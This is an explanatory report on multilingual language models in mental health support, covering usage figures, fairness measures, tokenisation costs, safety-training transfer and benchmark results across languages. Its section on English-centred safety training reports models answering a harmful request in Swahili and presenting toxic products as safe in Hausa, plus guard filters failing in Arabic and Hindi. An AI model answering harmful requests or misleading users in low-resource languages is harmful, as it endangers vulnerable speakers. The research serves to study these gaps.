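# Multilingual Large Language Models for Mental Health Support: Fairness, Reliability and Regulation Across Languages

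## Mental health chatbots in many languages: uses, terms and measures

A large language model (LLM) is a computer model trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. Current chatbots run on LLMs, and people talk to them about stress, loneliness, depression and thoughts of suicide in dozens of languages. Developers have done most of the training, testing and safety work in English, so someone who describes their distress in Bengali or Burmese may get a poorer or less safe reply than someone who writes the same thing in English. A language gap is a difference in the quality or safety of replies to comparable inputs in two languages. Its size depends on the tool, the language and, more than one might expect, which errors the tester counts.

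### Three kinds of tool

Companies build general-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, for use on any topic. A typical case is a person who uses ChatGPT for work emails and one night asks it how to get through a panic attack. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, point out that such a user does not have to look for a mental health service, because the disclosure begins inside a familiar tool. They surveyed 202 adults who had recently had mental health problems and had gone to a chatbot for emotional support. Most of them were already in clinical care, and the most common reason they gave for turning to AI was not wanting to burden other people.

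A purpose-built tool is an app or chatbot designed and offered for mental health support. Woebot, for example, delivered material from cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured talking treatment, to young adults in a randomised trial. Before LLMs, most mental health chatbots followed scripts or decision trees (*A Conditional Companion*, 2026). A clinician can read every line of a translated script before release. Newer tools such as Therabot, a generative chatbot that its developers refined with expert help, generate a new reply each time. Testers can check only a sample of these replies, and they have to repeat the check in every language.

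A clinical assistant is a tool that the clinician operates. *Large language models for the mental health community* (2025) describes LLMs that work on clinical notes and session transcripts to support diagnosis and monitoring. Translation is the use most directly related to language. For example, a psychiatrist at a first appointment might type a question into a translation app, show the patient the screen and read the answer back. *Multilingualism in mental health care* (Mösko, 2026) reports that mental health professionals regularly use such tools. However, a clinician who needs the translation cannot easily tell when it is wrong.

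These categories overlap. A psychologist who pastes notes into ChatGPT is using a general-purpose chatbot as a clinical assistant, and medical device and AI laws define categories of their own.

### How many people, and in which languages

The best-known figure on risk comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the groups. OpenAI warned that these estimates could change materially as its methods changed, but it does not seem to have replaced them. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but no new share at risk, and Varadarajan and colleagues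 were still citing 0.15% in November 2026. OpenAI (2026) reported more than one billion weekly users across its products by August of that year. If the 0.15% share still holds, between 1.3 and 1.5 million people a week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent.

More than half of active ChatGPT users now write mainly in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic are the most common of these languages. Among languages with at least a million users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have increased their share fastest since July 2023. If the risk were the same in every language, around 700,000 of the people in the suicide estimate would write mainly in a language other than English. This figure is uncertain because the 0.15% comes from OpenAI's own detection methods, and the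 company published no breakdown by language. If those methods miss more distress in Burmese than in other languages, they will undercount the Burmese speakers at risk.

Surveys count a much wider group, but their estimates vary. For the United Kingdom alone, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites an estimate that 8% of adults use AI for emotional purposes weekly, while *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* cites 37% who have turned to chatbots for mental health support. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) found 59%. The figures differ partly because the surveys asked different questions (weekly use or any use, "emotional purposes" or mental health) and probably also because of who joins online panels.

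The survey by Amat-Lefort and colleagues is still the most useful for comparing countries, because everyone answered the same questions. It covered 4,641 people in seven countries and six languages in November 2025. About 20% of respondents in France, Germany and the Netherlands had used a chatbot for emotional support, compared with 49% in Spain. Users most often wanted help with stress and anxiety (49%), and 18% wanted company to ease loneliness. British and American respondents held more favourable views even after the researchers adjusted for age, social status and religion, but country explained only 4% to 6% of the variation in attitudes.

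All six languages in that survey are European languages with plenty of digital text. The best figures on young people come only from English. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice by November 2025, up from 13.1% a year earlier, when the question was worded slightly differently. Figures are much scarcer outside Europe and the English-speaking countries. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* reports that nearly half of young respondents to a survey on a Chinese social platform had discussed mental health with a chatbot. For Africa, it reports only that use is rising, which it attributes to the scarcity of psychiatrists.

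### What people get without a chatbot

Language matters more in mental health care than in most of medicine because diagnosis depends more on what the patient says than on examinations or laboratory tests. Yet patients and clinicians often lack a common language. Mösko cites German psychiatric and cancer outpatient care, where 12% of migrant patients knew too little German for an ordinary appointment, and South Africa, where a communication barrier affected more than 80% of consultations and only 6% were held even partly in the patient's mother tongue. The South African figures come from publications from 2006 and 2007, one of them about a single children's hospital, so they give only a rough idea of the scale of the problem.

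Mösko lists five ways in which services cope, and finds limits in each:

- Clinicians simplify their own speech, with short sentences and few technical terms. This helps a patient who knows some of the language, but it cannot carry a complex diagnosis, an assessment of risk, informed consent or psychotherapy.
- Clinicians use translation tools. Google Translate is free and supports 249 languages. An evaluation of its English-to-Arabic translations of mental health information found critical errors, and patients' data may end up on outside servers. Mösko accepts these tools for registration and appointments if they protect confidentiality, and rejects them for diagnosis, consent, medication plans and therapy.
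- Services hand out multilingual forms, questionnaires and leaflets. These need regular updating by professional translators, and material that someone has adapted to the culture works better than material that someone has only translated.
- Some clinicians treat patients in a second language. Among 1,123 psychotherapists and psychiatrists in one German metropolitan area, 30% did so, in 25 languages between them. Supply seldom matches demand, and the few who speak a needed language can end up with outsized caseloads.
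- Interpreters sit in. Trained professionals are the preferred standard, but only 10 of 56 countries provide qualified interpreting free of charge to patients who need it. German community interpreters have had 25 hours of training on average, and 30% have had none. Where no professional is available, relatives step in, sometimes children, and they may leave out or distort what the patient said.

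A chatbot in a given language should be compared with the help its speakers would otherwise get, such as a relative who interprets, and with no care at all, because a clinician fluent in their language is seldom a realistic alternative. A chatbot could be clearly worse in Dari than in English and still be better than relying on a nephew to interpret. It could also be worse than no care if it reassures someone in danger. A study that compares a tool only with its own English version can show that speakers of one language are getting an inferior product, but not whether they would be better off without it.

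### Low-resource languages

Researchers call a language low-resource when it has little digital text and few labelled datasets (collections of examples that people have marked with the right answer) for training and testing models, regardless of how many people speak it. *Promoting health equity through linguistic justice* (Han, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of Arabic, Bengali, Hindi and Portuguese, which are among the ten most widely spoken languages in the world. In ROOTS, a large public training collection in 46 languages, the volume of Bengali text is 3.8% of the volume of English text, compared with 5.1% for Hindi, 15.4% for Arabic and 16.3% for Portuguese. A medical collection that Han and colleagues also examined contains none of the four languages.

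Han and colleagues estimate that more than five billion people speak low-resource languages. That total depends on which languages count as low-resource, and many researchers would not include Portuguese. The ROOTS corpus also dates from 2022, and the makers of the leading commercial models do not disclose their own training data mixture in comparable detail. It is safer to treat a language's resources as a matter of degree. Even so, Portuguese and Arabic, two of the three leading non-English languages on ChatGPT, are on Han and colleagues' list.

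### Recall, precision and F1

Suppose a tool has to flag messages that show a real risk of suicide. Testers run it on messages whose right answers they already know, and count. Four measures recur in this field:

- Accuracy is the share of all messages that the tool sorts correctly, risky and harmless together.
- Recall is the share of true cases that the tool catches. The miss rate is the rest, so a recall of 90% means a miss rate of 10%.
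- Precision is the share of flagged messages that are true cases.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the last two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It runs from 0 to 1 and sits closer to the lower of the two.

Suppose the tool screens 1,000 messages in each of two languages, and 100 in each show real risk. In language A, it misses 10 of the 100 and raises 90 false alarms. In language B, it misses 40 and raises 60 false alarms.

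| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases caught | 90 | 60 |
| True cases missed | 10 | 40 |
| False alarms | 90 | 60 |
| Harmless messages left alone | 810 | 840 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| Miss rate | 10% | 40% |
| F1 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The tool has the same accuracy and precision in both languages, but it is four times as likely to miss a person at risk who writes in language B. The accuracy figures don't reflect this difference because the 30 extra misses in B are offset by 30 fewer false alarms. Harmless messages also outnumber the others nine to one, so a tool that flagged nothing would have the same 90% accuracy.

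F1 reflects the gap here, but it can also hide one. A tool with 90% recall and 60% precision has the same F1, 0.72, as a tool with 60% recall and 90% precision. If a study reports only F1 by language, readers cannot tell whether the tool's problem in the weaker language is missed cases or false alarms.

Test sets also contain a much higher share of messages that indicate risk than real traffic does. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent, compared with 10% in the example. On a million real messages, with the error rates of language A, the tool would catch 450 of 500 true cases and raise about 100,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in 200 would be correct. OpenAI says that its own detection has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall for rare events. Precision on a test set is therefore a poor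 guide to precision in use. Recall on a test set is a better guide to recall in use, provided the test messages resemble what people actually write.

Small samples also make miss rates hard to compare, and they are common in languages with little labelled data. With 100 true cases per language, the 95% confidence intervals for the two miss rates are about 6% to 17% and 31% to 50%, which do not overlap. With 20 true cases per language, of which the tool missed 2 in one and 8 in the other, the intervals would overlap and chance could plausibly explain the gap.

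### Four meanings of fairness

People may mean different things when they call a tool fair across languages, and the same tool can be fair in one sense but not in another.

The weakest is equal accuracy. The tool in the example satisfies it.

Equal miss rates are a better requirement where a missed case can be fatal, and the example fails badly by this measure. The developer could lower the threshold for a flag in language B so that the tool catches more of the 40, but it would also bother more people who are in no danger. Varadarajan and colleagues found that the more severe people's own condition was, the less they wanted a chatbot to escalate a crisis. In the survey by McBain and colleagues, 63% of the young people who had sought a chatbot's advice on their mental health had told nobody, so a mistaken alert to a parent would expose something they had kept private. Equalizing miss rates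 would create a different unfairness if it caused many more false alarms in one language.

A third meaning is that the same content should be judged by the same standard in every language. A language-conditioned shift is a systematic change in a model's judgement of the same content when only the language changes. The example cannot show whether one occurred, because the 100 risky messages in language B are different from those in the other language and may be less direct. To find out, researchers have to give the model the same messages in both languages. But translations of English messages will rarely contain idioms of distress, which are culturally shared ways of expressing suffering that may name neither an emotion nor a diagnosis. A model could therefore judge both messages in every translated pair the same way and still miss distress as speakers of language B express it.

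The last meaning, equal access to human help, concerns what happens after a correct flag. ChatGPT shows local helplines, and OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an option for adults to name someone the company may alert if they seem to be in serious danger. Trained staff review each case first and aim to do so within an hour. The announcement does not state which languages those staff read. Connecting users to local help is part of localisation, which means adapting a tool to a place's services and customs as well as translating its words. A developer can do only part of this work, because a helpline number is of little use if nobody who answers speaks the caller's language.

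## Why a model can serve one language worse than another

A helpline in the user's language helps only if the chatbot recognises that the user needs it, and the user's language can cause errors at several steps before that. Suppose a man in Harare tells a chatbot in Shona that he has not slept for a week and is "thinking too much" (*kufungisisa*). A tokeniser splits his message into short units called tokens, from which the model computes a reply. The reply depends on the model's training text and on later training to follow instructions and behave safely. In many products a separate filter checks the message, the reply or both. Some products also translate the message into English and the reply back into Shona.

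### Training text

Outsiders can only estimate the mix of training data behind the leading chatbots, using the public text that most developers start with. The main source of that text is Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of more than 300 billion web pages. English accounts for nearly half of any month's crawl, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) reports that 49.5% of websites were in English in August 2026, followed by Spanish at 6.0% and German at 5.9%.

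Developers then filter this text and add more, which can tilt it further towards English. *MrBERT* (2026) presents a model that analyses text in European languages but does not chat. English makes up 67% of the model's 6.1 trillion training tokens, Ukrainian 0.9% and Maltese 0.03%. Developers may also have a reason to keep the shares of other languages small. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes a trillion-parameter open model whose multilingual data, in about 30 languages, makes up 4% of its pre-training text. Its developers found that lower-quality data in some languages, especially Arabic and Japanese, could considerably reduce the model's scores in English and Chinese.

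African languages have much less text on the web than Russian or French. According to *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), Russian accounts for 13.3% of the non-English documents in FineWeb2, a large web collection, French for 7%, and all African languages together for less than 0.5%. Swahili is one of the most widely spoken languages in Africa, yet its share of Common Crawl is below 0.1%. Some researchers therefore class it as low-resource, while others call it mid-resource because it has more curated datasets than Hausa. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) does not settle this disagreement.

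Even the text that exists may be of poor quality. Somali has about 25 million native speakers, roughly as many as Dutch. In the largest Somali web collection, *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) found garbled characters in 56.1% of documents and exact duplicates among 17.3%, even after the collection's makers had cleaned it. Common Crawl also leaves out pages that require a login, including much of social media, where people are more likely to describe their troubles in everyday words. A model may therefore learn a language with little online text mostly from news and religious texts, and handle headlines better than informal messages about personal distress.

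### Tokenisation

A tokeniser has a fixed vocabulary, typically of 100,000 to 260,000 tokens. Developers build it from a sample of text by merging the strings that most often occur together. A frequent word becomes one token, while a rare one is split into several, down to single bytes in scripts that the sample barely covers. English dominates these samples, as *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) explains, so the same content takes more tokens in most other languages. Long words with many prefixes and endings also raise the count.

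Ovcharov (2026), in *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, ran the same texts through six tokenisers in the 24 official languages of the European Union and in Ukrainian. Some of the results, in tokens per word:

| Language | Mean | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.23 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| Spanish | 1.46 | 1.31 | 1.61 |
| German | 1.76 | 1.55 | 1.98 |
| Polish | 2.25 | 1.88 | 2.60 |
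| Ukrainian | 2.66 | 2.16 | 3.62 |
| Finnish | 2.99 | 2.61 | 3.41 |
| Greek | 3.09 | 2.29 | 5.73 |

Ukrainian needs 18% more tokens per word than Polish, although their grammars are about equally complex. Ovcharov attributes the difference to a smaller amount of Ukrainian training text. The number of tokens also depends on the tokeniser. Google's Gemma 2 splits the Ukrainian word for "responsibility" into four pieces that roughly follow its parts, while Alibaba's Qwen3 splits it into nine, some of them single letters.

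The differences are larger outside Europe. *M-GATE* (2026) found that Mistral's tokeniser needs about 13 times as many tokens for Khmer as for similar English text, while Google's needs at most 3.4 times as many in any language tested. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) found that the tokeniser of OpenAI's GPT-5 uses 1.35 times as many tokens per word in Hausa as in English, 1.54 times as many in Swahili, 2.15 in Shona and 7.36 in Amharic, which has its own script. With Google's Gemma 4, the Amharic figure was 2.47. These per-word ratios overstate the extra tokens in a whole message when one word expresses what takes several in English, as often happens in Amharic and Finnish.

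A model's context window, the text it can process at once, holds a fixed number of tokens, so it fits less of a conversation in languages that need more tokens per word. By Somide's count, a window of 128,000 tokens holds about 105,000 words of English, 49,000 of Shona or 14,000 of Amharic. Most people type fewer than 14,000 words in one sitting, but the limit becomes a problem when a tool keeps weeks of history or its developer caps the history to save money. A cap of 8,000 tokens would keep about 6,600 English words but only 900 Amharic ones, so the model might no longer have access to something an Amharic speaker disclosed an hour earlier.

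Developers who rent a model usually pay per token as well. Somide estimates that a health triage service with 200,000 queries a month would pay about $51,000 a year in English and $377,000 in Amharic at GPT-5's prices. Replies in Amharic also take longer, because the model produces them one token at a time. A charity with a fixed budget might choose a weaker model for its Amharic users.

However, token counts are a poor guide to reply quality. Across 15 African languages, Somide found almost no correlation (0.04) between the token ratio and the scores of OpenAI's GPT-4o on three tests of knowledge and reasoning. Wolof needs only about 1.5 times as many tokens per word as English, yet GPT-4o averaged 37% in Wolof, compared with 59% in Amharic. A better tokeniser would make a Wolof tool cheaper to run but would not fix the shortage of Wolof training text.

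### Safety training in English

After the initial training on raw text, developers train the model on example conversations and on people's ratings of its replies. At this stage a chatbot learns to decline dangerous requests and to answer a suicidal message with concern and a helpline number. Most of this material is in English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, found that the usual methods depend on large annotated datasets and human feedback that most languages lack. This can affect people who are not trying to trick a model. In one case the review cites, an open OpenAI model answering in Hausa presented toxic local products as safe for people.

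Some behaviour carries over from English. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of the English boundary between safe and unsafe requests reaches Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi. A model represents each message internally as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists for unsafe English requests and subtracted the average for safe ones to get a direction, *e*, that marks the English boundary. They repeated this in each African language to get a second direction, *t*, then calculated (*e* · *t*) ÷ (*e* · *e*), the share of the English signal that carries over. A result of 100% would mean that all of it does, and a negative result means that unsafe requests shift the model's internal state in the opposite direction from English.

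| Language | Llama | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | −7.4% | 2.1% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −1.6% | −0.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | 27.3% | −7.4% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 5.8% | 3.7% | 8.6% |

Swahili in Llama was the only case where more than a tenth of the signal remained. The table covers translations that native speakers had corrected. When the same speakers rewrote the requests in a more local style, the results changed by about three percentage points at most, so stilted translation does not explain the loss. Mistral answered a harmful request in fluent Swahili when it should have declined, so poor comprehension does not explain the loss in at least that case. In other cases the models failed at the language, repeating themselves in Twi or corrupting the Amharic script. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) found a similar gradient in a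 somewhat larger model, which separated harmful from harmless requests best in English, less well in Belarusian and poorly in Yoruba, Tajik and Bashkir.

It is unclear how far this applies to current chatbots. Oppong and colleagues tested open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the way Amharic text was broken into tokens may have distorted the measurements. The tests also used requests for dangerous information, which a model should refuse, whereas it should keep talking to someone who says they want to die. Although the study is only weak evidence about how any given chatbot would answer the man in Harare, it is good evidence that developers cannot assume safety training in English carries over to other languages.

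### Filters that match words

A filter is a separate program that flags risky messages or replies. The simplest kind looks for words on a list, so it would flag a student's question about suicide statistics but miss a message from someone who writes that their family will soon be better off. More recent filters, called guard models, are language models, but they can also depend on the wording of a message rather than its meaning.

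Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, compared a keyword list, a trained classifier and three guard models in 11 languages. They tested them on hate speech, for which native speakers had already written both hateful statements without slurs or insults and harmless statements that resemble hate. In Arabic, the keyword list missed all of the hateful statements but flagged only 4.3% of the harmless ones, the second-lowest rate of any language. Counting only false alarms would have made the list seem to serve Arabic speakers unusually well.

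Larger models helped most languages but not all. The researchers measured how often a guard model scored a hateful statement above a harmless one, where 50% is chance. Between a small and a large version of the same model, the average for nine languages rose from 65% to 81%. Arabic rose only from 55% to 59%, and Hindi written in Latin letters, as many people type it in chats, stayed at 54%. Two of the three authors work for a company that makes safety software. The guard models were built to judge requests to chatbots, so hate speech is outside their main task. The test did not directly measure how well the models detect suicide risk, but a distressed message without alarming words also has to be judged by its meaning. A filter that cannot do this for hate speech in Arabic is unlikely to do much better with distress.

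### Idioms of distress and bodily complaints

The man in Harare mentions neither sadness nor suicide. In Shona, *kufungisisa* refers to both a symptom and a cause of emotional illness. The American diagnostic manual DSM-5 lists it as an idiom of distress, and more than 130 studies have reported similar expressions worldwide, according to *“Thinking a Lot” Among the Khwe of South Africa*. But *Understanding Depression Symptom Heterogeneity in South Asian Minority Groups* notes that the World Health Organization's classification, ICD-11, does not include repetitive negative thinking among the symptoms of depression. A model that checks the man's message against the official symptoms would find the lost sleep but could miss the rest.

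Idioms can also indicate severity. *Okweraliikirira and Okwenyamira* found that people living with HIV in Rakai, Uganda, distinguish *okweraliikirira*, worry or apprehension, from *okwenyamira*, being deep in thought, and generally regard the second as a later and more serious stage. An English speaker might well assume the reverse, since being deep in thought sounds harmless. Replacing such idioms with diagnostic terms does not fully solve the problem, because people may use an idiom for the lower stigma it carries. *Still Standing Inside* raises this possibility in a study of trauma among Khoekhoegowab speakers in Namibia.

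Some people describe depression through physical symptoms. In Nepal, a question about appetite worked poorly in a standard depression questionnaire, perhaps because stomach infections are common there. *Detection of depression in low resource settings* suggests asking instead about complaints such as headaches or *jham-jham*, a tingling sensation strongly associated with depression scores. In Haiti, a questionnaire built from Kreyòl idioms performed better than translated versions of standard scales. Because a headache may or may not be a sign of depression, a chatbot has to ask a follow-up question, and it can do so only if it has learned both possibilities.

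*Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (Sakai, An and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models have learned how cultures differ in describing depression. It cites an earlier clinical study in which 60% of Malaysian Chinese patients with depression presented with bodily symptoms, compared with 13% of white Australians. The researchers asked five models to answer as a depressed person from one of six countries and to choose from 14 symptoms. With English prompts, only 3 of 30 settings showed the expected difference between Asian and Western personas, and most models tended to choose the same symptoms whatever the country. Prompts in Japanese, Chinese or Hindi brought half of the settings closer to the clinical pattern, but the improvement was statistically significant for only one model, and GPT-4o moved further away. All five models are now old, and country is only a rough proxy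 for culture. Still, the results suggest that prompting a model in a language does not reliably lead it to describe illness as people from that culture do.

### Lower capability and shifted judgement

These causes produce two kinds of failure, which need different remedies. A model has lower capability in a language when it cannot interpret the message or write a sensible reply. A language-conditioned shift can occur even when the model interprets the message equally well in both languages. One way to tell them apart is to ask the model to restate the Shona message. If it cannot, it lacks capability. If it restates the message correctly but rates the risk lower than for an equivalent English one, the failure is a language-conditioned shift. Paired-prompt experiments measure how often such shifts occur.

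More training data may improve a model's capability in the languages it handles worse, and the amount needed may be smaller than expected. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) reports 220 training runs in which adding examples in even one language besides English to the later stage of training usually improved results in other languages, including English.

A shift may persist even after a model is trained on more Shona text, because the model can become fluent without learning how a Shona-speaking clinician would rate the risk. Developers need examples of those ratings, and the quality of the examples matters more than their number. In a Hindi study that Lemofouet and colleagues describe, 40,000 filtered examples of preferred replies worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. A model can also perform poorly in a language it was trained on. One of the guard models that Sabadin and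 colleagues tested had Arabic and Hindi among its training languages, but its rankings of statements in both were close to chance.

Some shifts in ratings between languages are also correct. A model that rated *okwenyamira* as more serious than its literal English translation would be right, and a developer who forced the two ratings to match would make the model worse.

### Replying directly or through English

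A developer can have the model reply directly in Shona, or translate the user's message into English and the model's reply back into Shona. Translation lets the model work in English, where its safety training and filters are strongest. This can work well. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a comparison in which translating text into English and then checking it for toxicity beat multilingual classifiers in most low-resource languages.

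But the translator can lose important meaning. "Thinking too much" may come out as "overthinking", which in English is a mild complaint. In languages that often leave out the subject, the translator has to guess who a sentence is about, such as who wants to disappear. The translator then converts the English reply back into the user's language, and the user never sees the English text that would reveal the mistake. If another company runs the translator, the message also ends up on that company's servers, a risk Mösko raised about clinicians' use of translation apps.

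A model that replies directly in the user's language works from the user's own words, but it depends on how much of the English safety training carries over, and it uses more tokens. It may also still rely on English. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that multilingual models use English as an internal intermediate step. An idiom could therefore lose its meaning inside the model, with no English text for a reviewer to check.

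Developers can also combine the two approaches by replying directly while running one filter on the original message and another on an English translation. If the first filter missed 40% of messages that show risk, the second missed 30%, and their misses were unrelated, only 12% would get past both. But both filters would probably miss many of the same indirect messages, so the share would be closer to 30%. The system would also produce false alarms from both filters.

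Existing tests offer little help in choosing between these designs. Uppadhyay and colleagues examined 242 multilingual datasets and found almost no safety tests for low-resource languages. If each language in each dataset is counted as one entry, 56% of the entries were translated from English. Translated material probably favours the design that translates, because a sentence that began in English is easy to translate back.

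## Tests against known answers: social media posts and clinical records

Researchers usually test a model on mental health text by giving it posts or clinical notes that people have already labelled and counting how often its labels match theirs. The label may be a diagnosis, a level of suicide risk or simply "depressed" or "not depressed". These tests cost little to run, and other researchers can repeat them on the same data. But a score is only as reliable as the labels. Someone who reads a tweet can judge whether it sounds depressed but can't tell from it whether the writer has depression. A hospital diagnosis is stronger evidence, although the psychiatrist also saw the patient and may have relied on information missing from the notes. Partly for this reason, *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a test built from the notes of a Romanian psychiatric hospital, replaces the hospital's diagnosis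 in every case with a new label based on the notes alone.

### Which languages researchers test

English dominates this research even more than it dominates the web. Bleuze, Fort and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction*, reviewed 201 papers from 2019 to 2024 that used language models to detect mental health conditions in real text. Of these, 76.1% used English data, 14.4% Chinese and 3.5% Arabic. Four papers used Thai, three used Portuguese and three used Japanese. The papers covered 18 languages in all. The review included only papers written in English, so it probably missed some work, particularly on Chinese and Japanese. Still, neither Hindi nor Bengali was among the six most common languages, even though 32 of the papers had an author based in India.

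About half of the papers on English data (75 of 153) never stated the language, compared with only 4 of the 29 papers on Chinese data. When the language was missing, readers had to work it out from the datasets or models, and could easily mistake a result about English posts for one about depression in general.

The range of topics is narrow too. Depression was a subject in 73.6% of the papers and suicide risk in 23.4%. Only 37.8% of the papers had an author with a medical affiliation. Most used social media posts and models related to BERT, an older type of language model that classifies text but does not chat. There is therefore much less evidence on current chatbots in languages other than English than one would expect from the number of papers.

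Data from non-English-speaking countries can also end up testing models only in English. *Ask Before You Diagnose* draws on Romanian notes, but a model translated them into English before any testing began, and the researchers released only the English version. A Romanian hospital can therefore learn little from the results about how a model would handle its notes in Romanian.

### Eight datasets in six languages

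In *Large Language Models for Mental Health*, Raihan, Puspo and colleagues (2026) tested models on posts that people wrote in Arabic, Bengali, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Thai. They used eight public datasets of 1,068 to 33,436 posts each. The task was to detect depression in four of the datasets and suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide) in the other four.

The seven models were three commercial ones (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2 Flash) and four open ones with 8 to 27 billion parameters. Each model received three kinds of prompt: a bare instruction, an instruction with five labelled examples, and an instruction to reason step by step while attending to the emotions in the post. These are the F1 scores with step-by-step prompts, next to the best score that an earlier, specialised classifier had reached on the same dataset:

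| Dataset | Earlier classifier | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2 Flash | R1 (14B) | Gemma 2 (27B) | Llama 3.2 (11B) | Ministral (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian, depression | – | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Thai, depression | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Bengali, depression | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
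| Arabic, depression | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Thai, suicidal ideation | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| Portuguese, suicidal ideation | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Arabic, suicidal ideation | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Spanish, suicidal ideation | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.21 |

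Without training on the task, GPT-4o or Claude matched or beat the earlier classifier on six of the seven datasets that had one. Some margins are only 0.01 or 0.02, and the earlier scores come from the original papers, which may have tested on different posts.

The small open models did much worse. On a dataset where half the posts show depression, flagging every post would give an F1 of 0.67. Ministral scored below that on all eight datasets, although they may be less evenly split. Size was not the only factor, since DeepSeek's R1, trained to reason before answering, beat Gemma 2 on six of the eight datasets with about half as many parameters. Xu and Abdullah (2026), in *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets*, found a similar gap between large and small models when models judged the severity of depression in paired dialogues.

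Raihan and colleagues conclude that step-by-step prompts work best, which holds for the commercial models on most datasets but not for the weakest models. GPT-4o's score on the Russian posts rose from 0.76 with a bare instruction to 0.87 with step-by-step prompts. Llama did better with five examples than with step-by-step prompts on five of the eight datasets, and Ministral did on four. A clinic that runs a small model on its own computers would have to test both kinds of prompt.

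The researchers also used a single graphics card to train the open models further on labelled posts, which is called fine-tuning. This improved results for 29 of the 32 combinations of open model and dataset, compared with the instruction alone. Ministral's average rose from about 0.36 to 0.58, and R1 reached 0.93 on the Arabic depression posts, close to GPT-4o's score. Two of the three declines were in Bengali, where Llama fell from 0.73 to 0.65. The gains probably overstate somewhat how well the models would do on other posts, because each model was tested on posts from the same collection it was trained on.

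### Why the scores do not rank languages

The datasets in the table differ in much more than language, so the table does not establish that the models handle Portuguese better than Spanish. The Russian posts come from the social network VKontakte, one Thai set comes from blogs, and the rest come from X. Experts labelled four of the datasets but not two others, and there is no information on who labelled the remaining two (Spanish posts and Arabic posts on suicidal ideation).

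Thai and Arabic each have two datasets, and a model's score can vary widely between them. Gemini scored 0.70 on one Thai set and 0.87 on the other. In Arabic, Llama scored 0.83 on depression and 0.61 on suicidal ideation, while Gemma did better on suicidal ideation (0.81) than on depression (0.67). These differences within one language are as large as most differences between languages.

Spanish has the lowest or joint lowest score for five of the seven models, although it has far more online text than Bengali or Thai. The Spanish dataset, the smallest of the eight, is a likelier explanation than a shortage of training text. None of the datasets is in English, so the study cannot measure the gap between English and other languages. It also reports only F1, so the miss rates are unknown. The results are more useful for ruling out models than for identifying languages in which the models perform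 poorly.

### Translating posts into English and back

Raihan and colleagues also tried to measure how translation affects the scores. They had a translation model turn each post into English and then back into its original language, and ran the same tests on the result. They report that scores fell slightly for Portuguese, Russian and Bengali, and more sharply for Spanish and Arabic, where the translation preserved less of the meaning.

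Their own figures do not support this. With step-by-step prompts, the loss in F1 is almost constant for each model, whatever the language:

| Model | Usual loss in F1 | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06 on all eight datasets | None |
| GPT-4o | 0.07 on all eight | None |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 0.09 on seven | Bengali 0.05 |
| R1 | 0.15 on seven | Bengali 0.04 |
| Ministral | 0.18 on six | Russian 0.09, Bengali 0.14 |
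| Llama 3.2 | 0.18 on five | Russian 0.14, Bengali 0.15, Thai depression a gain of 0.02 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.20 on seven | Bengali 0.18 |

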